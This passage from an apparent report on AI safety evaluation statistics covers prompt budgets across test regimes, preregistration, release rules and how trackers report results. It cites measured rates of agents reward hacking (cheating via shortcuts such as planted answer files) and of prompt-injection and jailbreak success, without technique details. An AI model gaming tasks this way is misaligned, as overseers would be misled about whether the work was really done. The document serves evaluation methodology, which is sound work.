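A designer with a budget of 200 prompts can test a few regimes thoroughly or many regimes lightly. Suppose that one regime in ten has a 5% failure probability, the rest never fail, and the designer draws $R$ regimes at random from a large population. With $n$ prompts in each, the chance of seeing any failure is

$$1-\left[1-0.1\,(1-0.95^{n})\right]^{R}.$$

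| Split of 200 prompts | Chance of including a bad regime | Chance of seeing any failure | 95% upper bound for one clean regime | 95% upper bound on the population mean if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regimes of 50 | 34% | 32% | 5.8% | 53% |
| 8 regimes of 25 | 57% | 45% | 11.3% | 31% |
| 20 regimes of 10 | 88% | 56% | 25.9% | 14% |

A test with four regimes usually misses the problem because it contains no bad regime. A test with 20 regimes usually contains at least one, but 10 prompts in a regime with a 5% failure probability produce a failure only 40% of the time. In this example, having few prompts per regime hides fewer problems than leaving out the bad regimes does, so spreading the prompts over more regimes finds failures more often.

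Testing more regimes with fewer prompts each supports a weaker conclusion about each regime. A company that will use a system in four known settings should test those four with 50 prompts each, because zero failures in 50 prompts limits a setting's failure probability to 5.8%, compared with 25.9% for zero failures in 10. Someone searching for unknown weaknesses, or making a claim about regimes in general, should prefer 20 regimes with 10 prompts each.

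The table treats all prompts as equally expensive, but each new regime also needs its own scenario, tools and grading rules. If building a regime costs as much as $c$ prompts, and two runs in the same regime have correlation $\rho$, the number of prompts per regime that gives the most precise mean over sampled regimes is

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}.$$

Suppose adding a regime uses as much of the budget as adding 16 prompts. For the two agents in *SkillSafetyBench* whose correlations were estimated earlier, the best size is about 11 prompts per regime at a correlation of 0.12 and about 28 at 0.02. The more regimes differ, the more of the budget should go to adding regimes instead of prompts.

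Some of the budget may also have to go to repeat runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents that diagnose the causes of faults three times on the same cases. With Luna, a weaker model, the agent Codex solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases, while a competing agent solved between 66% and 71%, so either agent could have won a comparison based on one pass. The share of cases solved in some passes but not all was 32% to 36% with Luna and 7% to 8% with Sol, a stronger model. A second pass over even part of a benchmark would show whether results vary as much as they did with Luna or as little as they did with Sol.

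### Naming the regimes before the test

Evaluators who choose the regimes after seeing the results can change both summary numbers without changing any result. For example, invented model A failed on 10 of 25 prompts in regime 1. Its evaluator might notice afterwards that 13 of those prompts are urgent requests, with 6 failures, and the other 12 appeal to authority, with 4 failures. Splitting regime 1 into these two groups would add one to the number of regimes with any failure and could also change the mean rate across regimes.

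| Regimes used for invented model A | Mean failure rate | Any-failure count | Worst-regime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 5% | 1 of 8 | 40% |
| Regime 1 split into 13 and 12 prompts | 8.8% | 2 of 9 | 46% |
| Regime 1 split into the 10 failed prompts and the other 15 | 11.1% | 1 of 9 | 100% |
| Each of the seven clean regimes split in two | 2.7% | 1 of 15 | 40% |

Splitting the failing regime raises the mean because the equal-weight average then includes its high rate twice, while splitting the clean regimes adds zeros and lowers the mean. Merging regimes can also change both the count and the mean. If C's evaluator combined regimes 1, 2 and 3, C's count would fall from 3 of 8 to 1 of 6 and its mean from 1.5% to 0.7%. The pooled rate stays the same in every case, so it is a useful check on a table whose regimes look arbitrary.

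Naming regimes in advance can be as simple as building them into the design, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) does with independent and chained tasks. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task through a shortcut instead of doing the work. A stronger safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, lists every preregistered hypothesis beside its outcome and separates the 97,246 preregistered model calls from the others in a total of about 110,000. Because a provider can change the model behind a name, the audit also had every grader score the same 12 essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end. A benchmark that tests its regimes on different days could use the same check.

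If a benchmark can't be run as planned, the report should show both the planned and the revised design. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) planned to compare 18 models but obtained usable results for 14, several of them closely related. It merged the 14 into seven families for the main analysis and kept the 14-model analysis as a check. An evaluator who has to merge regimes can do the same and report the planned number of regimes beside the revised number.

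A regime's design can also depend on results from before the main test. While building *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin and colleagues tested their attacks on strong agents and would have redesigned any risk domain in which no attack worked. No domain needed redesigning, because at least one attack in each had already worked on some agent. This is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but it makes failures in all six domains less surprising.

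### A complete table for the four invented models

This table reports the invented example with the eight regimes named in advance and treated as fixed. The intervals for the mean come from applying the exact method to all 200 runs, and the upper bounds in the worst-regime row hold for all eight regimes at once. The grader checks are also invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
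| Regime 1: failures/runs | 10/25 | 2/25 | 1/25 | 0/25 |
| Regime 2 | 0/25 | 2/25 | 1/25 | 0/25 |
| Regime 3 | 0/25 | 1/25 | 1/25 | 0/25 |
| Regime 4 | 0/25 | 1/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 |
| Regime 5 | 0/25 | 1/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 |
| Regime 6 | 0/25 | 1/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 |
| Regime 7 | 0/25 | 1/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 |
| Regime 8 | 0/25 | 1/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 |
| Mean failure rate (95% interval) | 5% (2.4% to 9.0%) | 5% (2.4% to 9.0%) | 1.5% (0.3% to 4.3%) | 0% (0% to 1.8%) |
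| Any-failure count, at 25 runs per regime | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Worst-regime rate (95% upper bound) | 40% (66%) | 8% (31%) | 4% (25%) | 0% (18%) |
| Runs per prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failures confirmed by people | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 | none to check |
| Missed failures found in 50 passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regimes | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |

The top eight rows matter most, because readers can calculate every rate and count from them. The last row is a warning against applying the intervals to other regimes. If the regimes were a random sample, the table should also include the much wider intervals for the share of regimes with any failure, such as 0.3% to 53% for A.

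The check of 50 passes is weak because finding no missed failures still allows a miss in up to 5.8% of passes, which is more than the mean failure rate of any of these models. With only 200 runs per model, people could read all 800 responses.

Many readers will see only one sentence about each model, so its wording matters as much as the table.

| Invented model | Correct summary | Misleading summary |
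|---|---|---|
| A | A failed on 10 of 25 prompts in regime 1 and on none of 175 elsewhere. | A fails 5% of the time. |
| B | B failed on one or two of 25 prompts in every regime, for a mean of 5%. | B is eight times as unsafe as A. |
| C | C failed once in each of three regimes, too few failures to show which regimes are riskier. | C is safe except in regimes 1, 2 and 3. |
| D | D had no failures in 200 runs, which is compatible with a mean failure probability of up to 1.8%. | D passed every safety test, so it does not fail. |

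All the misleading sentences are based on correct numbers. The one about A presents a test average as a forecast for every user, and the one about B presents a count of regimes as a failure rate. The sentences about C and D present an absence of observed failures as proof of safety.

### Using the numbers to decide on release

A developer might decide to release a system only if it has no failures in any regime. This rule becomes stricter as the test gets larger. A system with a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt, whatever the regime, would break the rule 18% of the time in a test of 200 prompts and 86.5% of the time in a test of 2,000.

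An alternative is to release the system if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its mean failure rate is at or below a limit set in advance. The table compares the two rules for a limit of 1%, with equal-sized regimes and independent runs. It covers two systems, one with a failure probability of 0.1% and one exactly at the limit.

| Prompts | No-failure rule: 0.1% system rejected | No-failure rule: 1% system released | Upper-bound rule: 0.1% system rejected | Upper-bound rule: 1% system released |
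|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.7% | 9% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% |

With 200 prompts, no system can pass the upper-bound rule, because even zero failures gives a bound of 1.5%, which is above the limit. The rule allows one failure in 500 prompts and 12 in 2,000. A larger test therefore gives a system whose true failure rate is below the limit a better chance of passing, while a system at or above the limit still has less than a 5% chance.

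A system like invented model A would pass a limit on the mean, so a release rule also needs a limit for each regime. Suppose the upper bound must be below 10% for the mean and below 25% for every regime, using the one-sided bound for a single regime. A and B both have a bound of about 8% for the mean. In their worst regimes, the bounds are 58% for A and 23% for B, so B, C and D would pass and A would fail. Only D would pass the no-failure rule.

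The single-regime bound needs no Bonferroni correction here. The rule releases a system only if every regime passes, and a regime whose true failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Checking a strict limit for each regime takes many prompts. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each of eight regimes takes at least 299 prompts per regime, or 2,392 in total, with no failures. A system with a 0.1% failure probability would pass this test only 9% of the time. With 1,000 prompts per regime, or 8,000 in total, the rule could allow up to four failures in each regime and would reject that system only about 3% of the time.

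For the most severe harms, a developer can still treat one confirmed failure as a reason to stop and investigate with a new, larger test of that regime. The developer then acts on the strong evidence that a single failure provides, without taking the absence of failures as permission to release.

Rankings can also use upper and lower bounds instead of raw scores. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard for difficult academic questions, ranks each model by counting how many others are significantly better and adding one. A model counts as significantly better if the bottom of its 95% interval is above the top of the other's. Applied to the mean failure rates in the table above, where lower is better, this rule puts C and D joint first and A and B joint second, because only D is significantly better than A or B.

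### What Gray Swan's tracker reports

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan funds the evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, but it developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose models the tracker also covers. The tracker reports reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. If each scenario is a regime, this is the mean failure rate.

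The mean for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.8%, but this is not enough to determine how many scenarios had any failures. With 100 runs per scenario, it would correspond to 20 cheating runs, which could all come from one scenario or from 20 different ones. A reader needs the rate in each scenario and the number of runs to tell these cases apart. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how similar the scenarios are.

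A high mean narrows the range of possible counts. According to iAfrica, the mean cheating rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. By the lower limit given earlier, they must have cheated at least once in at least 13 and 16 of the 25 scenarios, respectively. *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, concluded from the two means that these systems cheat on more than half of all tasks. That is true if one cheating run is enough for a task to count. It need not be true if a task counts only when the model usually cheats. For example, Grok 4.7 could reach its mean by always cheating in 12 scenarios and cheating in about 6% of runs in the other 13.

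The tracker's other results use different units. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance that an attacker breaks the safeguards in one attempt. For prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in content the system reads, iAfrica gives the share of cases compromised within 15 attacks, from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These 15-attack figures are not comparable with one-attempt figures. If attackers made all 15 attacks in every case, the average success rate per attack would be between one-fifteenth of the published figure and the figure itself, which is 0.15% to 2.3% for Argon and 6.3% to 94.3% for Nemotron.

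Gray Swan also runs public contests for attackers, and one set of results includes both kinds of number. Participants broke the models' safeguards in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. The average participant made about 1,260 attempts. If everyone had made that many, with the same chance of success on each, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once, so the participants' skill or number of attempts must have varied widely.

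A rate for each type of task can matter more than any ranking. The Center for AI Safety built CheatBench to measure how often agents take shortcuts such as using a planted answer file. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives one figure per model, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. But the benchmark has 10 task categories, and 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a second-hand account in Ukrainian, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of game tasks and 100% of report-writing and knowledge tasks. A column for the worst regime would show this risk to a company planning to use that model for reports.

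### What Humanity's First Exam reports

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions, comes closer to reporting both numbers. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, arranged in 136 families of four similar questions. A failure is a wrong answer, so the benchmark measures reliability and not safety. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, so their mean failure rates were 2% to 4%. The same five models scored 80.5% to 92.4% on the stricter family score, which requires a model to be right across repeated runs and across the versions of a question.

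If each family is a regime, the family score is the share of regimes with no failure, which gives the same information as the any-failure count. The two scores together also show how concentrated the errors are. Each family's result appears to depend on 16 answers, four to each of four questions. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, only 72% of families would have 16 correct answers. The leading model scored 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in relatively few families. Kelly and colleagues also report errors by subject, with 73% of wrong answers in visual perception.

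The family score counts families of questions, and a family can fail because of one question, so the score is easy to misread as a score for questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes the remaining 7.6% as roughly one in thirteen easy questions that trip up the best model, when it is one in thirteen families. The share of questions with any failure could be from 1.9% to 7.6% (about one in 53 to one in 13).

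Neither figure applies to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter would exclude every question that the models never fail, and about 82% of questions that each model fails 1% of the time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, so scores on later versions may not be comparable with these.

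Results for single abilities are much less certain than the totals. The benchmark covers 20 abilities, but causal reasoning has only two families and arithmetic three, compared with 13 for following constraints. By the zero-failure formula, a model with no failures in two families could still fail in up to 78% of similar families. Counting the abilities with any failure would also favor abilities with few families, because they have fewer chances to show a failure.

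### What a system card needs to include

The system cards that developers publish with new models are most informative when they give a rate per attempt and a rate per scenario from the same runs. Suppose a card reports that 1% of attacks succeeded and that 4% of scenarios had at least one success in 10 attempts. Dividing 1% by 4% gives an average success rate of 25% in the scenarios with any success. If every attempt had the same independent 1% chance of success, about 9.6% of scenarios would have had at least one, so the attacks worked much better in some scenarios than in others. The reader still can't tell which scenarios those were or how high the success rate was in the worst one.

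This calculation requires both rates, and Anthropic's card for Claude 2 gave only one. The card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives separate rates for two modes of thinking, but they don't show whether the same requests caused the failures in both modes. To show that, a card would have to include results for each prompt, or at least the number of prompts that failed in each mode and the number that failed in both.
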